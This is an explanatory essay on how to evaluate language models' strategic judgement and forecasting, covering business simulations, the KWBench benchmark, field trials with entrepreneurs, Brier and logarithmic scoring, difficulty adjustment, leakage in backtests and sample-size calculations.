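Evaluators who test models on Civilization usually want to learn how well the models would make real decisions. This requires a transfer claim, which is that a model that beats another at the game will also make better decisions in a specified kind of real situation, by more than the two models' general ability would predict. The comparison with general ability is needed because newer models are better at most things, so a geography quiz might otherwise predict real decisions just as well as the game does.

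Even if a game correctly ranks models by the quality of their advice, a model that beats people at the game may not give better advice than they do, because the game might suit all the models better than it suits people.

Both claims are doubtful because real strategy lacks several things that games provide. A game's rules stay fixed, whereas the Polish government can change the tax on bicycles in the middle of the spring season. The bicycle maker's directors may disagree about the firm's goal, which is usually known in a game. They also have to think of their own options, such as buying the Polish manufacturer or building bicycles for it under licence, whereas a game's harness lists the available moves, as CivBench did with its 76 tools. And the firm will enter Poland only once, so it can't discover a bad habit through repeated defeats, as game players can.

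Programs have beaten human experts at chess, Go and the war game StarCraft II, but this ability has not readily carried over to business, according to *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026). One reason is that the programs learned from large amounts of structured, repeatable data, which strategists rarely have. Language models can also use unstructured text, such as memos, so this precedent may not apply to them.

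The most direct test would be to train one copy of a language model on strategy games and a second copy for just as long on something unrelated, then compare their decisions on problems that look nothing like the games. Without the second copy, an evaluator couldn't separate the benefit of the games from the benefit of extra training. An easier approach is to make the game more like a business.

### Running a battery company

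Allen and McDonald, who teach at American business schools, had models play Back Bay Battery, a simulation used in many strategy and innovation courses. The player runs a fictional battery maker for eight simulated years. About 80 per cent of its revenue comes from an established kind of battery and the rest from supercapacitors, a newer technology that few customers want yet. Each year the player reads sales figures, customers' preferences and market news, then sets a price and a sales forecast for each technology. The player also divides a research budget among five kinds of improvement to each.

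Around the fourth year, cheap foreign competition cuts into sales of the old batteries, whatever the player does. Research on supercapacitors earns almost nothing for several years, but sales can grow very quickly once performance passes a threshold. Players who ignore supercapacitors end up with a profitable company that has nowhere to grow, while those who back them too early run out of money. Players are also fired if they lose money three years running or sell 50 per cent less than forecast in a single year. The best results usually come from protecting the old business while making modest early investments in the new one.

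The researchers measured total profit, total revenue, and revenue from supercapacitors in the final year, a proxy for the company's prospects. They scaled each result from 0 for the worst run in their data to 1 for the best, then averaged the three. A run with 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0 for supercapacitors scores 0.4, while a run with 0.5 on all three scores 0.5. An owner who wanted only profit would prefer the first run. Weighting the results equally is therefore a judgement about what a company should want, and players aren't told which result to pursue.

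The models' training data may have included descriptions of Back Bay Battery, a popular exercise, so Allen and McDonald changed the names. The exercise became EnergyCo, and supercapacitors became Quantum Storage Cells. When they asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, four described it in detail, but none gave useful information about EnergyCo. A model could still recognise the story of a new technology challenging an old one, but the researchers were happy for it to use that kind of general knowledge.

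The human comparison group was 249 second-year MBA students at a leading American university, using their first attempts between 2018 and 2025. The comparison is imprecise because the students' course covered this dilemma, which probably helped them, and some in the later years may have consulted ChatGPT against instructions. Their results also varied widely. The average profit was 62 million dollars, and the published standard error implies a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 80 million, so a model can beat the average student and still do much worse than the best students.

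Allen and McDonald tested 21 commercial models and 13 open ones, which anyone can download. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse than the students. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the average student. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 scored below the average student, although they were stronger on most other tests. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored below the average student. The open models generally did worse than the commercial ones.

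GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made high profits from the old batteries and neglected the new ones. GPT-5, for example, paused all research on supercapacitors because the work would take too long and supercapacitors didn't suit what customers currently wanted.

Allen and McDonald describe this as a decline in the newest models and suggest that training for programming, chat and science may have made models worse at handling uncertainty. Age can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini have the same release date, yet one did badly and the other did well. Among earlier models, those with higher scores on a test of PhD-level science also did better in the simulation, but among the latest ones the relationship reversed. The simulation therefore seems to measure something other than general competence, though that might be a quirk of the exercise rather than strategic judgement.

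The ranking also depends on whether the simulation can fire the player. In an easier mode where it never does, GPT-5.2 came first and o3-mini did noticeably worse. Much of o3-mini's earlier success had come from cautious prices that kept it in the job, and it had invested very little in supercapacitors. GPT-5 and o3 still neglected the new technology in this mode, but GPT-5.2's result makes it hard to claim a general decline.

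In the other check, the researchers told the models to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better than before, but not as well as the best models had done without this instruction. Models like o3-mini now spent too much on supercapacitors and were fired much earlier in the simulation. This makes it less likely that GPT-5 did badly only because it assumed the goal was profit. That is still possible, because neither set of instructions explained how the researchers would score the run.

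### The designer's theory

Clayton Christensen, one of the simulation's two designers, was famous for the theory that successful companies fail because they neglect new technologies that their main customers don't yet want. Back Bay Battery builds this theory into its rules. Supercapacitors can take off in any run where the player funds the right research for long enough, so players who believe the theory start with an advantage, and those who doubt it will score badly even if they have good reasons.

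Real technologies often fail, so a manager may be right to stop funding one for the reasons GPT-5 gave, that it takes years and suits few customers. A simulation of market entry could have the same flaw. If its designer believed that early entrants always win, a memo advising against entering Poland would lose every time.

The results still have some value despite this objection. The simulation also penalizes players who move into the new technology too early, as it did the models that followed the second set of instructions, so players have to get the timing right. But the simulation involves no chance, and the old batteries decline on much the same schedule every time.

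Allen and McDonald accept that they tested a single setting with a fairly fixed structure, but they don't answer the objection directly. They propose families of simulations that vary the time horizon, the number of decisions and how the decisions affect one another. They also want some problems that resemble no familiar case. These simulations would be most useful if the new technology failed in some of them, because a model would then have to read the evidence in each one instead of applying one theory to all of them.

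They also acknowledge that Back Bay Battery has no rivals who make their own decisions. It represents competition through news and falling prices. Even a perfect score would therefore be little evidence that a model could predict how the Polish manufacturer will respond.

### Noticing that other people have plans

A model playing a game can tell from its instructions that it is in one, but requests at work rarely indicate that a situation calls for strategic reasoning. Suppose a larger company offers to buy the bicycle maker, on condition that the owners reply within 48 hours and then negotiate with nobody else for 60 days. A model evaluating the offer might compare the price with the firm's expected profits, and do so perfectly, without considering why the buyer is in a hurry. The conditions keep the owners from finding out what others would pay, which suggests that the buyer thinks the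 firm is worth more than it has offered.

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether models notice, without a hint, when somebody has hidden motives or a misleading incentive, or has left something out. Of its 223 tasks, 185 come from real professional incidents and the rest from other benchmarks. Each task gives the model a realistic request containing such a problem, usually with raw documents, and there is no mention of strategy in the instructions.

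In one task, the model drafts an improvement plan for a senior engineer whose behaviour has led three colleagues to resign. The task documents show that he once sued an employer for wrongful dismissal and that he alone maintains three critical systems. A conventional plan would ask him to take part in code reviews and behave professionally, but if he later sued, he could say that his colleagues had refused to cooperate or that his manager's idea of professional behaviour was biased. Every leading model wrote a conventional plan and scored zero.

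It scored zero because of a mandatory gate. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, marks each answer against 15 yes-or-no criteria, of which five are mandatory, five are good to have and five describe ideal work. Failing any mandatory criterion reduces the whole score to zero. An answer that meets all five receives

score = 0.40 + 0.35*g* + 0.25*i*,

where *g* is the share of good-to-have criteria it meets and *i* the share of ideal ones. With four of the first and three of the second, the score is 0.40 + 0.28 + 0.15 = 0.83. An answer that meets every optional criterion but only four mandatory ones gets nothing. Maloo argues that this is fair because one bad clause can ruin a legal document, and because a polished answer to the wrong question is more dangerous than one that is obviously incomplete.

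Claude Opus 4.6 did best. It passed the gate on 61 of the 219 tasks it completed (27.9 per cent), and its passing answers averaged 82.6 per cent, giving it an overall score of 22.6 per cent. GPT-5.4 came second with 17.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 still met about 60 per cent of the good-to-have criteria on the tasks it failed, so a simple average of all the criteria would have hidden many of its failures.

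The two leading models mostly succeeded on different tasks. Together they passed 82, but both passed only 26 of these. The eight best models together passed 113, which is why Maloo suggests combining several models. But a company that used all eight would still need someone to work out which memo was based on a correct understanding of the problem.

The gate also makes a model's pass rate much lower than its success rate on individual criteria. A model that met each of five mandatory criteria 77.5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would meet all five on 28 per cent of tasks (0.775⁵). Real criteria are probably not independent, but the calculation shows that a model can fail most tasks while meeting most of the criteria. Maloo has no human scores for comparison either, so it is unclear how many tasks an experienced manager would pass.

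The results also don't prove that models fail mainly because they don't recognise the problem. Maloo reports that the same models can explain the relevant ideas when asked directly. Running the same tasks with a hint would show whether they can also apply those ideas to a particular case, but Maloo leaves that for later work. The answer key is open to the same objection as Back Bay Battery. Practitioners checked that the scenarios were realistic, but Maloo made the final choice of criteria. A buyer might set a short deadline because its financing is about to expire, and a model that sensibly treated the deadline as ambiguous could fail.

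*Mean Articulation Machines* argues that language models favour whatever their training text says most often, so they handle well-documented strategic tasks well and novel ones badly. This would explain answers like the conventional improvement plan. Maloo suspects instead that developers have trained models to be agreeable, which discourages them from suggesting that a colleague or a buyer may have selfish motives. Both explanations fit the results. But *Mean Articulation Machines* also claims that such models cannot make scientific breakthroughs, and AI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 shows that this is wrong. Its similar claim about strategy therefore needs separate evidence.

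Newer models have replaced the ones Maloo tested, but another test suggests that complicated office work remains difficult. AA-Briefcase gives models projects that would last several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score but met every criterion on only 3 per cent of the tasks. Stronger models tended to satisfy the obvious requirements but miss details that they could find only by combining several sources, and a board would find these mistakes harder to spot than a missing file.

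### Trials with real businesses

The trial that comes closest to testing business advice itself took place in Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 640 owners of small businesses, from poultry farms to fast-food shops, to two groups. One group could ask an assistant built on GPT-4 for advice over WhatsApp. The other received a standard business guide, which hardly anyone seems to have used. The researchers surveyed both groups about revenue and profits four times over two months.

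On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. The estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. In an analysis registered in advance, Otis and colleagues also looked separately at businesses that had started out above and below the median. The weaker businesses lost 0.09 standard deviations, or nearly 10 per cent of revenue or profit, while the stronger ones gained 0.19, or about 15 per cent. The loss is better established than the gain, because its confidence interval runs from −0.15 to −0.03, while the interval for the gain runs from −0.02 to 0.38 and so includes zero.

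In a February 2024 draft, the researchers thought this difference arose because the weaker owners had asked about harder problems. A later version and the published article, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found that both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice but acted on different parts of it. Weaker owners were especially likely to adopt generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and advertising more, while stronger owners picked out specific ones, such as stocking a popular new detergent for a car wash or finding another source of power during blackouts. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the weaker owners lacked the judgement to filter out bad advice.

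If that is right, the trial is mainly evidence about how people use advice. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, and deciding which to follow itself takes strategic judgement. A better adviser might have helped more with that decision, for instance by warning a struggling shop that it couldn't afford to cut its prices.

GPT-4 also did badly in Back Bay Battery, but results for one model can't show whether success in a simulation predicts useful advice. To test that, researchers would have to give some owners advice from a model that does well in the simulation and others advice from one that does badly, then compare their profits. The trial would need to be large, because with 640 owners the confidence interval for the average effect was 0.22 standard deviations wide, and halving it would take about 2,560 owners. The difference between two good models could also be smaller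 than the difference between a model and an unread guide.

In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) tested how better use of AI affects a firm. In a trial with 515 fast-growing start-ups, they showed some of the firms how others had reorganised their work around AI, and those firms found 44 per cent more uses for it. The trial changed what managers knew about using AI but not the quality of its advice, so even a large rise in these firms' profits would be weak evidence of a model's strategic judgement.

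Other trials measure what people write with AI's help. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble wrote proposals for real product problems. Outside experts rated the proposals from individuals with AI as highly as those from teams without it, but these ratings don't show which products would have sold.

This distinction mattered in a trial with 758 management consultants, which Allen and McDonald summarise. On a business case beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation, but graders still gave their write-ups higher marks. Judged by those marks alone, the AI would have looked like a success. Earlier work by Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, has the same problem. They found that language models could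 write and evaluate start-ups' plans about as well as entrepreneurs and investors, but investors can be wrong about which start-ups will succeed.

If a model ran a small business itself, no owner would choose among its suggestions. But profits would also depend on how well the model carried out its plans, including whether it remembered to order stock. Models in CivBench had this problem when they forgot to found the cities they had planned. Luck would strongly affect a single shop's profits, so researchers would need many shops.

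A trial at Bocconi University in Milan separates judgement from execution by asking managers about a decision that somebody else has carried out. Its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists describe trials in advance, says the researchers planned to recruit at least 400 managers from medical technology and biotechnology in April and May 2026. Each would assess a real acquisition using web search alone, GPT-5.4, or a specialised system called Aristotle, and give probabilities of success. The researchers first planned to have experts rate the managers' reasoning, but revised the plan so that one of the main measures is a Brier score based on whether the acquired business meets seven objectives that its board set. Those results won't exist before the end of 2028.

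Even then, all 400 managers will have judged the same acquisition. A manager who gave it an 80 per cent chance of success would have a Brier score of 0.04 if it succeeded and 0.64 if it failed. If one of the AI systems simply makes managers more optimistic, its users will appear to have better judgement than the others if the deal succeeds and worse judgement if it fails.

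## How is a forecasting record scored?

A Brier score for a single acquisition, like the one in the Bocconi trial, depends mostly on luck. Over hundreds of questions, the luck starts to average out and the score becomes evidence of the forecaster's skill. The quality of that evidence depends on the scoring rule, the choice of questions and whether the model could have known the answers.

### The Brier score

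Suppose a model gives an 80 per cent chance that the Polish ministry will renew its subsidy for electric bicycles, a 60 per cent chance that the local manufacturer will cut its prices, and a 10 per cent chance that another foreign firm will enter the market. The ministry renews the subsidy, and the other two events don't happen. If 1 stands for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, the errors are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so

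Brier score = (0.2² + 0.6² + 0.1²) / 3 = 0.41 / 3 ≈ 0.137.

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens. Squaring makes large errors count much more than small ones. Here the forecast about the price cut accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the total.

The rule also makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p*. The penalty will be (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and *p*² with probability 1 − *q*. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, show that this adds up to

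expected score = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes the chance is 70 per cent expects a score of 0.21 for saying so, 0.25 for saying 90 per cent and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Some rules that look sensible are not strictly proper. If the evaluator averaged the plain errors instead of their squares, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for saying 70 per cent and only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

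Squared probabilities are hard to interpret, so some leaderboards use the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always saying 50 per cent scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. The model with the three Polish forecasts scores 63, which doesn't mean that it was right 63 per cent of the time. They originally wrote that the index is strictly proper too, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which published the post, corrected the claim after a reader pointed out that on a single question the index amounts to the plain error. The index still ranks forecasters in the same order as their average Brier scores.

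### Logarithmic scores and trading profit

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It also rewards honesty, but it penalizes confident mistakes far more. The table shows the penalties for an event that didn't happen, using natural logarithms with the sign reversed so that lower is better.

| Stated probability | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
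|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |

If an event does not happen, raising its forecast from 99 to 99.9 per cent barely changes the Brier score but increases the logarithmic penalty by half, and a forecast of 100 per cent receives an infinite logarithmic penalty. This severity is useful if a decision depends on whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in a thousand, but it also makes the logarithmic score sensitive to mistakes in the answer key. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1 to 5 per cent when software settles questions by searching the web. With such errors, a forecaster can improve its logarithmic score by giving less extreme probabilities than it believes.

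Evaluators can also let models bet on a prediction market, but profit depends on the size and timing of the bets as well as on the forecasts. People on these markets trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's probability. Suppose a contract that pays 1 euro if the Polish ministry renews the subsidy costs 60 cents, and three models all put the chance at 70 per cent. The first buys ten contracts and the second buys 10,000. The third also buys, but sells when a rumour pushes the price down to 45 cents. When the ministry renews the subsidy, the first model makes 4 euros, the second makes 4,000, and the third has lost 15 cents per contract. Each earns the same Brier score, 0.09, because their forecasts were identical.

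Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a trial in which six models traded real money for 57 days. The models lost between 16 and 30.8 per cent on one exchange, Kalshi, and an average of 1.1 per cent on another, Polymarket. Forecasting ability is unlikely to explain a gap that large, although the exchanges list different questions. Paleka and colleagues still recommend trading as a final test, because a forecaster can't make a steady profit by repeating what market prices already reflect.

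### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives many events a 70 per cent probability, about 70 per cent of them will happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

Suppose the bicycle maker asks which of 20 countries will introduce a subsidy next year, and eight do. One forecaster gives every country a 40 per cent chance. Another gives ten countries 80 per cent, of which seven introduce a subsidy, and the other ten countries 10 per cent, of which one does. A formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 splits their Brier scores into parts:

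Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination.

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and here it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The evaluator groups the forecasts by stated probability to calculate the other two parts. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and the share of all events that happened, which is 40 per cent.

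| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% for every country | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% for ten, 10% for ten | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.155 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless to a firm choosing where to launch. An evaluator who ranked forecasters by calibration alone would still rank it top. Paleka and colleagues give a similar example of a forecaster who assigns each of 100 cardinals a 1 per cent chance of becoming pope.

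Calibration still matters when the firm has to act on a probability. In the earlier example, entering Poland would earn 30 million euros or lose 20 million, so it pays only if the chance of success is above 40 per cent. If a model forecasts 50 per cent when the true frequency is 30 per cent, the firm would enter at an expected loss, even if the model had ranked all 20 countries correctly.

Evaluators can also misread the probabilities that models give. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi and concluded that extended reasoning harms calibration, because a version of GPT-5.2 that reasons at length had the worst calibration by far. But that model may have been scored on the wrong probability. Nel asked each model for a yes-or-no answer and its confidence that the answer was yes. According to the paper's counts,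 GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a confidence below 50 per cent only once, so it was probably stating its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. If so, a correct "no" with 95 per cent confidence received a penalty of 0.90 instead of 0.0025. Three of the other models show the same pattern less strongly. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the best calibration, does not show it.

### Comparing scores from different questions

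Nel also compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, and the paper compares this with a range of 0.15 to 0.20 for superforecasters, citing a 2015 book. It concludes that the model is approaching expert performance but not matching it, although the superforecasters did not answer the same questions.

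On Nel's questions, 40 per cent of the answers were "yes", so somebody who knew only that figure and forecast 40 per cent every time would score 0.24. On a set where only 10 per cent were "yes", the same method would score 0.09, better than the range quoted for superforecasters. A difference of 0.05 between two groups who answered different questions may therefore not reflect any difference in skill.

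Old human scores may also use a different scale. In the tournament that *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes, Brier scores ran from 0 to 2, so a constant forecast of 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question scored 0.5. The organisers also averaged each forecaster's score over every day a question was open. Forecasters could revise their answers as news came in, whereas Nel's models answered once.

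A forecasting score can depend more on the mix of topics than on the choice of model. Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models about 3,000 questions from Polymarket in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* On the more recent half of the questions, the four Claude models had overall scores within 0.009 of each other, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sport (lower is better). A test with more weather questions would make any of these models look better.

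The safest way to compare two forecasters is to use only questions that both answered. When that is impossible, evaluators can subtract the score of a reference forecast from each forecaster's score on each question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses the median of a human crowd as the reference, and *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses the average score of the competing systems.

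ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, introduced as a continuously updated test, has to compare models with superforecasters who answered its questions once, in July 2024. It now uses a difficulty adjustment, for which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

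For questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. For questions about data series, such as share prices, a statistical model estimates the difficulty from how well all the forecasters did. Suppose the market price implies a 60 per cent chance of an event that doesn't happen. The difficulty is 0.36, so a model that forecast 50 per cent and scored 0.25 did better than the market by 0.11. On another question, the market price implies a 5 per cent chance of an event that doesn't happen, so the difficulty is 0.0025. A model that forecast 15 per cent scored 0.0225, which is 0.02 worse than the market. The second model has the better raw score, but the first ranks higher once the scores are adjusted for difficulty.

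The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, checked the method in simulations where it knew each forecaster's true ability, according to Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026). Rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by raw Brier score. The real comparison is harder than most such cases because some models share no questions with the superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 is one of these models, and that its position relative to the superforecasters depends entirely on other models that link the two question sets. Good Judgment therefore objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the comparison is partly extrapolation. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in the result because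 it sells superforecasters' services.

The adjustment also assumes that a forecaster's edge over the market is about the same on hard and easy questions, but Dominus found that when the market's error rises by 0.1, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067. A set of hard questions therefore makes the average forecaster look better than they are. However, correcting for this changed the superforecasters' result by less than 0.001.

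Even an adjusted score can change while the forecasts stay the same. On ForecastBench's index, the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although they had made no new forecasts. The formula adds back the average difficulty of the questions, which had risen by 37 per cent as harder ones entered the pool. A fair comparison therefore needs scores from the same day.

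A market baseline can also isolate what a forecaster adds to the market price. ForecastBench shows many of its entrants that price, and Bastani and colleagues report that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. A model that copied the price would score about 71 on the index in August 2026, which looks respectable. Subtracting the score of the price the model saw would reduce its result to zero.

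### Prospective tests and backtests

In a prospective test, the model answers before the event, so no training data or web page can contain the outcome. ForecastBench, for example, uses 500 new questions every two weeks. Scoring is slow because the outcomes have to be known first. ForecastBench lists a new model only after about 50 days of results, and questions about the next five years take five years to score. The questions are also limited to events that are still pending.

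In a backtest, a model forecasts events that have already happened, and the testers try to keep it from knowing the outcomes. A bicycle maker could ask a model in 2026 to forecast, as of January 2025, whether each of 200 competitors would enter a new country that year, and score the forecasts the same afternoon. A backtest can also compare a model with people who answered the same questions years ago. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), for example, reports a test of a forecasting system on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024. But a backtest is only as reliable as its protection against leakage, and the answers can reach the model in several ways.

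**Training data.** The usual precaution is to ask only about events after a model's training cutoff, the date when its training data supposedly end. Developers publish these dates for users' information but don't guarantee them. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when the American and Chinese presidents had met that year, it replied that it didn't know. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November, though this may have been a guess based on earlier reports that a meeting was likely. The researchers suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

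Researchers don't always follow even the stated training cutoffs. Li, Li and Cong treat questions settled from 30 June 2025 onwards as beyond the training data of all their models, but their table lists later cutoffs for three of the four Claude models, the latest in January 2026. Those models may therefore have seen some of the answers.

Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff doesn't work as a test for leakage. They tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorised any answers. Four of them still did better on the older questions, a pattern that auditors interpret as leakage. A model can legitimately do better on questions settled nearer its cutoff, because its training data becomes outdated as time passes. Zhang and Stadie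 prove that scores alone can't separate this effect from leakage.

Even a small leak of later news can distort a forecasting score considerably. Suppose a model with no knowledge of later news would give 40 per cent to an event that happened, for a penalty of 0.36. If a vague memory of that news moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 70 per cent, the penalty falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

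One of their remedies is to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, since ordinary knowledge should fade gradually. The other is to compare the model with a second one that can't have seen the answers and whose knowledge becomes outdated at a similar rate.

Most forecasting systems search the web, and search engines' date filters are unreliable. Publishers update pages without changing the date, and an old article may appear beside today's headlines. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo with a date limit of September 2024 and found a page dated January that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize the organisation won in October.

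The order of search results can also reveal later events. A search for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, before the Covid-19 pandemic, prominently featured the city's virology institute. Even if every page is old, later events have affected how the search engine ranks them.

The way questions are chosen for a forecasting test can give away their answers. Suppose an evaluator in 2026 collects questions that people asked in 2023 and keeps those that already have answers. One question is whether Poland will abolish its bicycle subsidy before 2030. If the subsidy still existed, the question would still be open, so its presence in the test shows that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found a similar flaw in at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published dataset and 10 per cent in another.

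Questions that a model writes from old news articles have a related problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question asked whether somebody would find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block in Detroit. Hardly anyone would think to ask that beforehand, so a forecaster can guess that the answer is yes. Even weak classifiers could use such clues to answer more than 80 per cent of the yes-or-no questions in the same dataset correctly.

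### Hindcast: a backtest built to limit leakage

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, July 2026) replays Polymarket questions with an archive of Reddit instead of the live web. The archive contains about 18.3 million posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026, and nobody can edit it.

Each question has its own cutoff, which is the day before the market closed or the last day of the archive, whichever came first. For half of the questions, the cutoff was at least 23 days before the close. The model searches, reads the results, notes what it still needs to know and searches again, for up to three rounds by default. The database checks the exact time of every post and returns only those written before the cutoff. The model then gives a probability, which the researchers can compare with both the outcome and the market price at the cutoff. To limit leakage through training, they used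 nine open models that predate the period covered by the questions.

Each model also answered without the archive, which shows how much the evidence helped. Searching improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B's score improved the most in relative terms, as it fell from 0.234 to 0.179. Searching did the most harm on entertainment questions, nearly all of which asked whether a song would top the American charts. Most songs don't, so a model without the archive was usually right to say no. With the archive, models took fans' enthusiasm as evidence of success.

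Hindcast does a good job of keeping models from finding the outcomes through search, but the outcomes still influenced which questions were included. The researchers began with 3,427 settled markets. They had Qwen3-32B, one of the nine models tested, search the archive for evidence, and kept only the markets where it found strong support for the correct answer. Someone forecasting at the time couldn't have known which questions those were. The measured gains from searching are therefore probably larger than a forecaster would get on questions chosen in advance.

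Hindcast also selected its final 216 markets so that about half of the answers were "yes", although 83 per cent of the original answers were "no". Always forecasting the share of "yes" answers in the set would score about 0.14 on the original markets but 0.25 on the selected ones. Scores from Hindcast therefore can't be compared with scores from Polymarket as a whole.

FABench, a newer backtest, also tries to prevent bias in the choice of questions. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, generate many of its questions by rule from official calendars. One is whether British economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 would exceed the 0.6 per cent first published for the previous quarter. The rule sets that threshold from figures already public on the forecast date, so the outcome can't influence it.

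FABench combines an archive with live web search. Before a forecasting model sees a live page, a second model, which is not shown the question or its answer, checks whether the text could have been public on the forecast date. The second model withheld 16 per cent of about 300,000 pages, including some that were probably harmless but had no clear date. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote some of the first 287 questions when they could see the outcomes, so this set falls short of the design.

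### How many questions are enough?

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether one model's average Brier score is really 0.01 better than another's. She gives both models the same questions and subtracts one score from the other on each. If these paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the number of independent questions she needs is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 / 0.01)² = 7.84 × 100 = 784.

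The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives her an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. She would need 3,136 questions to detect a difference of 0.005.

A standard deviation of 0.1 is realistic for similar models. A formula that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive gives this value when two models' forecasts always differ by 10 percentage points on events with an even chance of happening. If the forecasts differed by 15 points, the standard deviation would be 0.15 and she would need 1,764 questions.

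Testing both models on the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed, because a surprising event hurts both scores and its effect mostly cancels out of the difference between them. If each model had its own questions, and its scores on them had a standard deviation of 0.25, the comparison would need about 9,800 questions per model.

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but one event often settles many of them. The result of an American presidential election affects questions about tariffs, student loans and the war in Ukraine, so a model that guesses the winner correctly gains on all of them. If the questions come in groups of ten and the paired differences within each group have a correlation of 0.3, each group provides only as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 2.7 independent questions. The evaluator then needs about 2,900 questions instead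 of 784.

By this calculation, many published tests are small. With 216 independent markets and the same standard deviation, Hindcast could reliably detect a difference of about 0.019 between two models, but it would be less sensitive if some markets were related. Ye and colleagues ran each model five times, which averages out variation in the model's answers but doesn't add events. The margins of error in their main results reflect only differences between runs.

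Evaluators can reduce the problem by limiting how many questions they take from one subject. Nel used at most two from each series of Kalshi markets. Evaluators can also calculate margins of error by resampling whole groups of related questions, as Zhang and Stadie do, so that a hundred questions about one election don't count as a hundred separate pieces of evidence.

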